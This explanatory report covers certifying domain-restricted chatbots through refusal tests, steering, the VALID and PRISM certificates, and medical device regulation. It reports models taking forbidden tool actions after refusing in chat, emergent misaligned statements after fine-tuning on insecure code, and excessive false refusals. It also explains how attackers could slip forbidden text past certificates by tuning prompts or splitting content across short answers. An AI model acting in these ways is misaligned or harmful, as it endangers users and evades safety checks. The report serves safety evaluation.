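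Their test of conversations is more worrying for ordinary use. They gave an agent for personnel matters a reworded out-of-domain question it was likely to answer, then asked it another out-of-domain question. Llama-3.3 70B refused 69% of reworded questions at the start of a conversation, but only 3% after it had answered one. Its refusals of direct questions fell from nearly 100% to 53%. Gemma-3 27B kept refusing direct questions, but its refusals of reworded ones fell from 74% to 23%. If a customer's questions drift from headaches to divorce, one mistaken answer could therefore make the next more likely.

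### Reminders and longer instructions

Lei and colleagues tried two simple fixes that each add a sentence or two after the user's question. One tells the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The other tells it to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding, which can remove wording that disguises what the user is asking.

The reminder about the system prompt worked well for Llama-3.3 70B, increasing refusals of reworded questions from 4% to 85% and the score from 53.92 to 94.99, while false refusals rose only from 0.4% to 1.7%. For Gemma-3 27B, the same reminder increased false refusals from 26% to 63%, and the score fell. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score also fell, because its false refusals rose from 3% to 43%. GPT-5's score rose slightly with either addition, to about 92, and its false refusals stayed below 2%.

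The effect of the system-prompt reminder also depends on language. It helped Mistral 24B in English, but in Hindi the model's false refusals rose from 33% to 81%. A company that certifies a chatbot in English and Spanish therefore has to test such a change in both languages.

Longer system prompts can also make a model refuse more legitimate questions. The researchers divided their prompts into eight parts and added them one at a time. With only the first part, Mistral 24B refused 7% of reworded questions and wrongly refused 9% of legitimate ones. With all eight, it refused 77% of reworded questions but also 28% of legitimate ones. Adding more instructions did not always help. Llama-3.3 70B's refusals of direct questions peaked at 85% with six parts and fell to 71% with eight.

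Developers who can reach a model's internals can also use activation steering, which adds numbers to a layer while the model runs to push it towards refusing. *Steering to Say No* (2026) tested this on models that take both images and text, and in 41 of 48 comparisons they refused more out-of-domain questions with steering than with fine-tuning. That count does not include false refusals, which steering can also increase. In a small experiment by Lei and colleagues, steering made an 8-billion-parameter model refuse 39% of reworded questions to an appointment scheduler, up from none, but the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 77% to 65%.

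### What narrowing can damage

Fine-tuning a model for one job can change how it behaves elsewhere. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were disturbing in this way, while the original model gave none. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, and in their experiments the effect appeared in up to 40% of answers to general questions.

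The effect disappeared when Betley's team changed the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, so specialised training doesn't always make a model malicious. The effect seems to depend on examples that show the model harming an unsuspecting user. A pharmacy that trains its model on correct answers and polite refusals faces much less risk, but it would have reason to worry if wrong doses got into the training data.

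Harmless training data can cause a milder problem. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers weakened models' refusals of dangerous requests. A company that narrows a model should therefore repeat the general safety tests afterwards, because the developer tested the model before the change.

Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Into the Gray Zone* that a professional or specialist context can weaken a model's ordinary refusals. A medical chatbot has such a context in every conversation, so testers need to check its refusals with the real system prompt in place.

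### When a refusal does not stop an action

The pharmacy's chatbot is allowed to call the pharmacist, and other companies let theirs place orders or change records. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out when it has the tools to do so.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave five open models matching versions of each request, one as plain chat and the others with tools, such as one that retrieves a patient's record. A program then checked each action against fixed rules and flagged it if, for example, the model asked for protected health data or wrote "skip_approval" where an approval number belonged.

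The models refused between 44% and 76% of harmful requests in chat. When they got the matching version of a refused request with tools, they took a forbidden action in 10% to 52% of cases. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate of forbidden actions, although it refused 75% of the requests in chat. Command R 7B refused 67% and had the lowest rate of forbidden actions, partly because it seldom used tools.

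The prompts with tools also named the tools, so wording may explain part of the gap. The models are fairly old and small, and the experiment recorded their actions without carrying them out. The percentages may therefore be quite different for a current commercial agent. But they are high enough that a certifier should not accept chat refusals as evidence about actions.

Safety reminders in the system prompt helped some models more than others. Compared with a neutral prompt, they reduced the rate of forbidden actions after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Steering Qwen3-14B as strongly as possible while keeping its output readable reduced forbidden actions from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but also reduced its tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering strong enough to remove nearly all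 forbidden actions also removed 87% to 90% of harmless tool use. Steering mainly made the models act less often, and most of the actions they still took on harmful requests broke the rules.

A test of an agent therefore needs legitimate actions that look risky as well as forbidden ones. *AgentBoundary* (2026) pairs the two, keeping the tools and the task the same and changing only the facts that make an action acceptable, such as whether the user has permission. For the pharmacy, one pair could be a request to send a customer's medication history to her doctor with her consent and the same request without it. A chatbot that refused both would pass a test made up only of forbidden actions, even though it should have sent the history when the customer had consented.

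## Mathematical certificates for staying in a domain

A filter that stops every off-topic prompt in a test can still fail on a new one written by an attacker. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Cornelius Emde and colleagues look for a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt, which they call domain certification. Their algorithm, VALID, provides this guarantee by running a general model together with a much smaller one. The guarantee is sound, but it limits only the probability of each exact answer, and a pharmacy would want a stronger guarantee.

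### What the certificates promise

An atomic certificate concerns one particular answer, y. A system has such a certificate, with limit ε_y, if

probability of y given x ≤ ε_y, for every prompt x

"Every prompt" includes jailbreaks, gibberish and text in any language. Suppose y is a 30-word recipe for tax fraud and its limit is 10⁻⁹. Then no single prompt has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing exactly those 30 words. Limits from sampled tests instead apply to an average over prompts like those in the sample.

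A domain certificate applies one limit, ε, to a whole set F of forbidden answers:

probability of y given x ≤ ε, for every prompt x and every answer y in F

F can leave out some texts that fall outside the domain. When choosing what to put in F, Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone would want to extract a text and whether it could hurt somebody. A medical chatbot that writes "The sky is blue" three times has left its domain, but no attacker would bother to extract that text. Tax fraud instructions clearly belong in F. A love poem might too, because a company pays for the computation when people use its medical chatbot to write poetry.

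An ordinary chatbot has no useful certificate of this kind. If a user tells it to repeat a sentence, it may do so almost every time, so the only known upper limit on the probability of that sentence across all prompts is 1.

### How VALID works

VALID uses two models. L, a large general model, writes the answers. G, the guide, is a small model trained only on text from the domain. G calculates the probability of an answer without using the prompt. A pharmacy could train G on thousands of good answers about painkillers, so that G gives "Take one tablet with water" a much higher probability than a sentence about tax returns.

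For each prompt x, the system does the following:

1. L writes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. A program computes L(y|x), the probability that L writes this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that G writes it with no prompt at all.
3. If log₂( L(y|x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN, the user gets the answer.
4. Otherwise the program discards the answer and L tries again. After T rejected answers, the system declines the request.

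The company chooses k and T in advance. A smaller k makes the check stricter. With k = 2, an answer passes if L assigns the answer's tokens, on average, at most four times the probability that G does.

The threshold grows with the length of the answer because the gap between the models does too. Suppose L gives every token a probability of 0.1, while G gives 0.05 to tokens in an in-domain answer and 0.01 to tokens in an out-of-domain one. The logarithm grows by 1 per token inside the domain and by 3.3 outside it. A fixed threshold of 20 would reject in-domain answers longer than 20 tokens but accept out-of-domain answers of up to six tokens.

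The idea comes from research on copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), by Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak, proposes keeping a model's output probabilities close to those of a "safe" model trained without a given book or picture. The model is then unlikely to copy that work unless the safe model would have produced something similar by chance. In VALID, the guide serves as the safe model.

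### Why no prompt can exceed the limit

The proof takes only a few lines. Let M be the complete system, and choose any prompt x and any answer y. If y fails the check for this prompt, the system never returns it, so M(y|x) = 0. If y passes, then rearranging the check gives

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

In each round, L writes y with probability L(y|x), and there are at most T rounds. Therefore

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

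The attacker controls only x, and x does not appear on the right-hand side. A jailbreak that makes L more likely to write y also raises the ratio in step 3, and the program discards the answer once the ratio is too high.

The attacker therefore has to look for a prompt that makes L fairly *unlikely* to write the forbidden answer. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The cow drinks milk". If the user tells L to repeat the sentence, L is very likely to write it, so the check may reject it. If the user asks which animal drinks milk, the sentence may pass the check, but L will seldom reply in exactly those words.

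Suppose N = 10, k = 2 and T = 1, and L gives each token a probability of 0.1.

| | In-domain answer | Out-of-domain answer |
|---|---|---|
| G's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| log₂ of the ratio for the whole answer | 10 | 33.2 |
| Threshold, kN | 20 | 20 |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |
| Limit for any prompt | About 10⁻⁷ | About 10⁻¹⁴ |

For this prompt, the system returns the out-of-domain answer with probability zero. The limit is 10⁻¹⁴ rather than zero because an attacker could find a better prompt, for which L gives each token a probability of 0.04. That is exactly four times G's probability for each token, so the answer just passes, but L writes the whole answer with a probability of only 0.04¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

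The limit is weak for short answers. With the same probabilities, a two-token out-of-domain answer has a limit of 0.04², or about 1 in 600. The limit is also weak for any text to which G assigns high probability. With k = 2, if G gives each token a probability of 0.25 or more, the limit is 1 or higher, which excludes no answer.

### Three experiments

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains. They trained each guide from scratch, and even the largest had less than a fortieth as many parameters as the model it checked.

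| Domain | General model | Guide | Forbidden text for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible and other texts |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109 million | Newsgroup posts on other subjects, plus the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | General-knowledge answers with medical categories removed |

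The medical guide was trained on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a collection based on medical research, and on answers that Llama generated for some of the same questions. The training took about two hours on eight high-end chips.

When the researchers set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of in-domain answers, at least 95% of the forbidden answers in each domain had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. For the median forbidden answer in the medical test, the limit was about 10²⁴ times lower than the probability that Llama gave the same answer after an ordinary prompt.

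Those answers came from existing datasets. When Llama wrote the out-of-domain answers itself, as it would in a real product, the median improved to a factor of about 10³³, but for a tenth of the answers the limit was at least 100 million times *higher* than Llama's own probability. For that tenth, the certificate helps only against prompts that make the answer far more likely than an ordinary question does.

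The team measured how the certificate affects accuracy on the PubMedQA benchmark, whose questions have the answer yes, no or maybe. A question counted as correct only if Llama chose the right option and the check also accepted the dataset's written answer. Llama scored 73.4% without a certificate and 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ on every forbidden answer in the test set. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, it scored 47.7%, losing about a third of the correct answers it had without a certificate.

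The score fell much more on medical and related questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models. It dropped from 37.1% with a limit of 1, which imposes no restriction, to 14.1% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. The guide had learned the style of PubMedQA answers, and exam answers are worded differently. Emde and colleagues expect that training the guide on exam-style answers would help. A pharmacy would have the same problem if it trained its guide on package leaflets and its chatbot gave correct advice in a more conversational style.

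Allowing the model five attempts instead of one roughly halved the false rejection rate at most settings, while raising the limit only fivefold. If each attempt at a legitimate question had an independent 20% chance of rejection, five attempts would reduce false rejections to about 3 in 10,000. The rate only halved, so the system probably rejects many of the same questions every time. Extra attempts don't help at temperatures near zero, where L writes nearly the same answer each time.

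A small model trained only on painkillers is unlikely to be able to explain tax fraud, but it may also answer questions about painkillers less well than a large general model. In an artificial task that involved sorting characters, a small model trained only on that task produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the larger general model. A small model used as a guide can be good enough to recognise the domain without being good enough to answer the questions itself.

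### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately, not their combined probability. Emde and colleagues imagine a company that handles 10 requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. They suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ per request. For a single forbidden answer, that allows at most about 0.3 occurrences a year. But if F contains 10,000 forbidden answers, each with this limit, the certificate allows up to about 3,150 forbidden answers a year.

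Ten thousand is also a small number of forbidden answers. If each of ten tokens in a harmful sentence has ten sensible alternatives, there are 10 billion versions of the sentence. If the certificate limits the probability of each version to 10⁻⁹, the limits add up to 10. Since no probability can exceed 1, the certificate would not rule out a system that gave one or another of these versions every time.

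Adding up the formula for all forbidden answers of length N gives a limit on their total probability:

M(any forbidden answer of length N | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(F)

Here G(F) is the probability that the guide, writing on its own, produces any forbidden answer of that length. With N = 10, k = 2 and T = 1, the multiplier is about a million. To limit the total to 1 in 1,000, the company would have to show that its guide writes a forbidden answer less than once in a billion attempts. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 3 billion samples with no forbidden answers. For answers of 100 tokens, the multiplier is about 10⁶⁰, and no feasible number of samples would be enough.

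Nobody can list all the forbidden answers, so the researchers set k using a sample of them. If the sample contains 1,000 answers and all of them are within the limit, then at 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 1,000 further answers from the same source exceed it. Attackers can look for these exceptions, or for forbidden answers unlike any in the sample. For the newsgroup data, the researchers used the 99.99th percentile instead of the maximum because some of the most probable texts were nonsense, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" repeated over and over. The atomic certificate avoids this problem, since a regulator with a list of 500 especially dangerous answers can calculate the limit for each one exactly, without assuming anything about the attacker.

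Because the guide never receives the prompt, it also can't be used to check whether an answer fits the question. Suppose a company certifies a chatbot for tax advice. "Once a year" is a good answer if someone asks how often a tax report is due, but it is off-topic and terrible advice if they ask how often to shower. The guide gives the answer the same probability in both cases. The company could train L to repeat the subject in its answers, as in "You should shower once a year", which the guide would be more likely to reject. The company can't show the prompt to the guide, because an attacker could then influence both models and the proof would fail.

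The most important gap for a pharmacy is that the guide cannot reliably distinguish a correct answer from a dangerous one. "Take two tablets" and "Take twelve tablets" differ by one word, and both read like text about painkillers. Emde and colleagues say their guides may not separate sentences that look alike but mean opposite things, and that VALID is likely incapable of "aligning" a model "rather than shushing it".

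An attacker can also spread a forbidden text over several answers. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that this defeats the copyright guarantee that VALID is based on. A model can satisfy that guarantee for every single prompt and still let a user with a fixed series of prompts recover a protected work word for word, a few bits at a time. Cohen does not discuss VALID, but VALID also limits each answer separately. Someone could ask a medical chatbot a long series of yes-or-no questions about building a weapon. "Yes" is an ordinary medical answer, and so short that the formula hardly limits it.

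Cohen's other attack probably does not carry over to VALID. It relies on a prompt that describes the ideas in a protected work, which may lead even the safe model to reproduce the work, whereas VALID's guide receives no prompt.

### Replacing the guide

The certificate depends heavily on the guide, and a model trained from scratch on one subject has little language understanding. PRISM, the method in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), instead starts from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that already has general language skills. That model also assigns fairly high probability to tax advice and film reviews, so PRISM trains it further on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects.

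The two most successful versions train the guide differently. PRISM-GA raises the probability of medical answers and lowers that of others. PRISM-BC turns the guide into a classifier that gives each answer a single score, high for medical answers and low for others. The proof of VALID's limit does not require G(y) to be a probability, so it also works with a classifier's score, provided the classifier does not receive the prompt.

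The table compares the original PubMedQA results with the ones from the new study.

| Guide | No certificate | Limit of 10⁻⁵ | Limit of 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, original study | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, new study | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Zhang and colleagues used the guide that Emde's team had released, yet VALID's score at the stricter limit fell from 47.7% to almost zero. The most likely reason is that the new list of forbidden answers added conversations with ChatGPT and answers written by Llama models. Because k has to be strict enough for the hardest answer on the list, a certificate's ε means very little unless the list is also named.

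VALID also did badly on real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats with 25 language models. It had to reject more than half of the legitimate medical answers to get any limit below 1 on the non-medical ones. It could still separate medical answers from others well when the researchers chose the threshold only for that purpose. Certification is harder because it depends on the worst forbidden answer, not a typical one. PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC achieved limits below 1 while rejecting fewer than 20% of legitimate answers, and PRISM-BC did so even when rejecting fewer than 5%.

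PRISM-BC appears to have almost no drawbacks in these results, but its limits mean less than the original ones. The guide's probabilities for all answers of a given length add up to at most 1, which made it possible to set a limit, however weak, on the total for a group of answers. A classifier's scores have no such constraint, so 10 billion versions of a harmful sentence could each have a tiny limit without there being a useful limit on the group. Training can also lower the scores for forbidden text almost indefinitely. In one test, PRISM-GA's median improvement over the original model was about 15,000 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 155 for VALID. That figure shows how strongly the guide rejects text it recognises as foreign, but not how it will score a harmful answer that resembles medical text.

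To test for such answers, the researchers reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and had a language model write convincing explanations for the false ones. They measured how often each guide ranked a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. VALID scored 0.80, slightly worse than an untrained Llama-3.2-1B at 0.84, and PRISM-BC scored 0.92. One model wrote all the false explanations, so PRISM-BC's score may partly reflect that model's style. Even if it does not, a score of 0.92 means a false answer outranks a true one about one time in 12. PRISM also still has the "Once a year" problem, since its guide does not receive the prompt either.

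### Certificates for other properties

Researchers have developed certificates for several other properties of language models. Each gives a firm result by holding something fixed, and they differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

| Certificate | What it limits | Prompts it covers | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | The probability of each forbidden answer | All | Both models, the threshold and the forbidden list |
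| Small prompt changes | Whether a verdict can change | Those within a few words of one prompt | The original prompt and the number of changes |
| Bias | Unequal treatment of groups | Random variants of chosen prompts | The prompts, the groups and the judge |
| Knowledge | Wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions | Questions like those in a test sample | The source of questions and the thresholds |
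| Multi-turn risk | The chance that a conversation turns harmful | Random conversations from a stated model of users | The model of users and the judge |
| Checked pipeline | Whether an output or action breaks a written rule | All | The rule and the facts that it takes as given |

A certificate for small prompt changes guarantees that an attacker who alters only a few words cannot change the result. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) hides random parts of the prompt, runs the model on many of these partial copies and takes a vote. Suppose each copy keeps 10 of a prompt's 100 words. If an attacker replaces one word, only 10% of the copies contain it, so the attacker cannot overturn a lead of more than 20 percentage points. If the attacker replaces five, about 42% of the copies contain at least one of them, and the lead has to exceed 83 points.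 Seven replacements affect more than half the copies, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. If the vote is too close, the system abstains. Like VALID, the certificate covers attacks that nobody has tried, but it does not cover a jailbreak that rewrites the whole prompt.

In 2024, Isha Chaudhary and colleagues proposed certificates for bias based on sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. They add random text to these prompts, including variants of known jailbreaks, and estimate upper and lower bounds on the probability that the answers are free of bias. Chengxiao Wang and colleagues used a similar approach for conversations in 2025. They model a conversation as a random walk through related questions and bound the probability that it leads to a catastrophic answer. Unlike VALID, this addresses attacks spread over many messages, but only for users who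 choose questions the way the random walk does.

*Lumos* lets testers describe almost any such distribution of prompts in a small programming language. In one test, Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gave incorrect and unsafe answers with at least 90% probability when a car had to turn right in the rain. In another, Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address under hostile prompts. These results, like the lower limits Nazeri and colleagues calculate for a single prompt, are most useful for showing that a system is unsafe.

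*C-SafeGen* (2026) instead calculates upper limits on the risk of unsafe output for a given model configuration. These limits hold with high probability and, unlike VALID's, cover unsafe output in general rather than one exact text. Certificates for the judges that grade answers also depend on the configuration. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how often a judge is wrong, but only for a given chatbot, system prompt, sampling method and distribution of user prompts. If the pharmacy rewrites its system prompt, its certificate for the judge no longer applies, even though the judge is the same. The limit also has to be looser if testers try several instructions for the judge on the test data and keep the best one.

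Certificates for knowledge put an upper limit on how often a model answers when it should not. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates questions that have no answer from those the model would get wrong. It uses one set of questions to choose a threshold for each problem, then keeps both thresholds fixed and calculates upper limits on the two risks from a second set. Both limits hold together at 90% confidence. The main comparison allowed a risk of 15% for unanswerable questions and 50% for wrong answers. A method that only checked whether a question could be answered failed to meet the 50% target. With models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, its upper limits on wrong answers were 56% and 61%. These figures are too high for a pharmacy to accept for doses, but the study shows why a chatbot needs separate checks for missing information and for its own mistakes.

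A checked pipeline proves something about how a language model's output is handled, without certifying the model itself. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026), a language model proposes designs, and a conventional program calculates from fixed inputs whether each one meets its goal. With an earlier checker that let the model supply the number to be certified, Llama 3.3 70B got a false certificate for one of 25 physically impossible goals. When the program calculated the number itself, there were no false certificates. With that change, a weaker model makes the system less useful but not less safe. Llama's designs earned certificates for 33 of 50 achievable goals, compared with 44 for Gemini's.

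A program can rarely calculate the right answer to a question about medicines. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) therefore attempts to prove only that an output meets a written specification, not that it is correct about the world. A program called Lean checks the proofs, which cover steps such as comparing an answer's claims with source documents. In one test, this comparison caught every contradiction planted in the material and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other cases. It still relies on a language model to split the answer into claims and to judge whether a document contradicts them.

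Koomullil also tested rules for an agent that works with files. The proof-checked system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions planted in the test, compared with 28% for a simple list of banned commands, and it blocked no legitimate deletions or similar actions. The other third got through because the written rules did not cover them, and the system's log showed which rules needed extending. The pharmacy's dose filter is also a checked pipeline, and its proof likewise covers only the doses that the filter recognises.

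## Testing whether answers inside a domain are safe: medicine

The small guide models in VALID's medical experiment could recognise medical text but could not reliably tell a correct answer from a dangerous one. Someone who knows medicine has to judge the answers, and then someone has to decide how much checking is enough. Medical device regulators have made such decisions for decades. They approve a product for its intended use, so medicine shows how certification within a domain works in practice.

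### How approval depends on intended use

In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the evidence against the purpose, users and setting that the maker declares. Most devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

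This procedure can require little clinical evidence. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and three to an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Most of the devices are for radiology, where a maker can test accuracy on stored images. However, accurate readings don't always improve patients' health.

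EU law also starts from what the maker says the product is for, called the intended purpose. Regulators look for it in the label, the instructions, the advertising and the maker's clinical evaluation. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, a private company called a notified body reviews the evidence and must also approve later changes that could affect safety.

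The German maker of Prof. Valmed announced in 2025 that its assistant, which uses a language model to answer doctors' questions, had been certified as a class IIb medical device. Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence, because EU law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices.

The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, asks software makers in its guidance to state a product's function, patients, users and setting. It also runs a trial scheme called the AI Airlock, in which it works out with companies how to test products that don't fit the existing rules well. Taking part does not mean a product is approved. The first participants included a Philips tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports and Automedica's SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines.

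### An insulin app with a language model

By November 2026, the FDA had cleared an insulin app that UpDoc (2026), its maker, describes as the first cleared product to use a language model to talk to patients. But a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive after August 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI and none with generative AI.

The two statements may rest on different definitions. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA counts a device as generative only if generative AI is integral to its output or functionality. In UpDoc, a conventional program calculates the dose, and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the language model only handles the conversation. The published clearance documents mention "voice and chat interfaces" but no language model.

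The app is a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes. A doctor or other trained professional chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals, doses and symptoms by speaking or typing, and the app applies the rule. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

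The maker compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator without a chat interface. The summary published with the clearance letter from FDA (2025) lists software, cybersecurity and usability tests, and states that "no clinical testing was performed". Patients and professionals had to carry out the critical tasks in the usability tests, but FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* does not give the number who took part. FDA guidance recommends at least 15 people from each user group. If 15 patients all succeed, the test rules out only error rates above about 18%.

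The design limits the damage the language model can do. Suppose a patient says her blood sugar is 70 and the app records 170. The program might then increase her insulin when her blood sugar is already low. By default, a single adjustment cannot exceed 20%, so a dose of 20 units could rise to at most 24. Three such mistakes in a row could raise it to almost 35 units, unless the doctor had set a lower maximum. So the conversation needs testing too, even though the dose calculation is fixed.

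The FDA also approved a plan for future changes. UpDoc can add new insulin products, adjust default settings or translate the app into Spanish or Mandarin without a new application if the updated software passes every test in the plan and the dosing logic stays the same. Any change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety needs a new application. The published categories of change do not include replacing the language model. Translations should also get more than a software check, because chatbots can behave quite differently in another language.

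### What the FDA may ask of generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about generative devices. The FDA's page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither guidance nor a set of expectations for evidence. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent hundreds of comments by early November.

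According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers it impractical to test every conceivable input. It would instead assess a device somewhat like a doctor, who qualifies without having treated every possible case. The maker would first run standard tests of the finished product, then confirm the results with real or realistic patients.

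The amount of evidence needed would depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. In the FDA paper's examples, listed in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Telling someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust insulin, is high risk, even if the product only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not reduce the risk. AILuminate, by contrast, counts some medical advice as a violation only if the disclaimer is missing.

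Ten groups of tests cover skills such as recognising emergencies, staying in scope, calculating doses and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. Sending too many people to hospital and refusing too many legitimate questions both count as failures. To confirm the results, a maker could run the product on old patient records, let it answer in a clinic without showing anyone the answers, have it talk to trained actors, ask doctors to grade real cases, or run a trial. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the FDA is concerned about conversations that gradually move from general information to instructions.

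The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, strongly supports this, because a study before launch covers only one version and one group of patients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, replies that the FDA has offered this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it. She also points out that the paper leaves open how makers should set pass marks and that choosing sample sizes will be hard.

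Monitoring finds rare failures slowly. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a week and gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000. If pharmacists review 200 random conversations a week, they will need five weeks on average to find the first dangerous answer. By then, about 50 customers will have received one. Monitoring can therefore replace some testing of minor errors, but not of errors that could kill someone.

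Many makers will also build on a model that another company can change at any time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the maker must evaluate the finished device, whatever is known about the model inside it. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily share confidential information about their models with the agency, and asks how makers should detect changes. A pharmacy could use a contract to keep the model's version fixed, and repeat its tests before accepting a new one.

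### Conversations graded by doctors' criteria

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test with 5,000 health conversations. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote the grading criteria, and that a language model generated most of the conversations from situations the doctors had listed. There are 48,562 criteria in all, with a median of 11 for each conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes these as rubrics, with positive or negative points for each criterion. The score is

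score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a man describes crushing chest pain. An answer can earn 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 7 for explaining what may be wrong, 6 for asking about his medicines and 5 for plain language. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance could be fatal, but it still gets 18 of 28 points, or 64%. That is higher than the 60% average of o3, the best model in OpenAI's original study.

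*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each, gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them. A poor answer therefore cannot collect a few easy points. But an answer that met 29 criteria and missed only the one about calling an ambulance would still pass the threshold. A certifier needs some criteria that an answer must meet to pass.

Averages also hide differences between repeated answers to the same question. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that HealthBench scores fall by a third in the worst case, and that models handle emergencies and requests for missing information unreliably. OpenAI measured the worst case by generating up to 16 answers to each conversation and keeping the lowest score. This measure is useful to a certifier because many patients may ask the same question.

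GPT-4.1 decided which criteria an answer met. OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, roughly 55% to 75% of the time depending on the subject. The grading is therefore reasonable for comparing models, but it is a poor basis for claims about a failure rate of one in a thousand, because the judges disagree far more often than that.

### Trials with patients

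A trial can show whether a chatbot helps people. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a psychotherapy chatbot that uses a language model. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 could use Therabot and 104 stayed on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and concerns about eating also improved more with Therabot.

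The comparison shows that Therabot was better than waiting, but people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. Comparing Therabot with a simpler app or a general chatbot would have shown how much of the benefit came from Therabot itself.

The trial provides weaker evidence of safety. Staff monitored the conversations and intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate answers, such as medical advice. The results therefore apply to Therabot with staff watching. Even if none of its 106 users had come to harm, the trial could rule out only rates of harm above about 3%. The FDA had not authorised any AI device for mental health when Steptoe wrote about UpDoc's launch in 2026.

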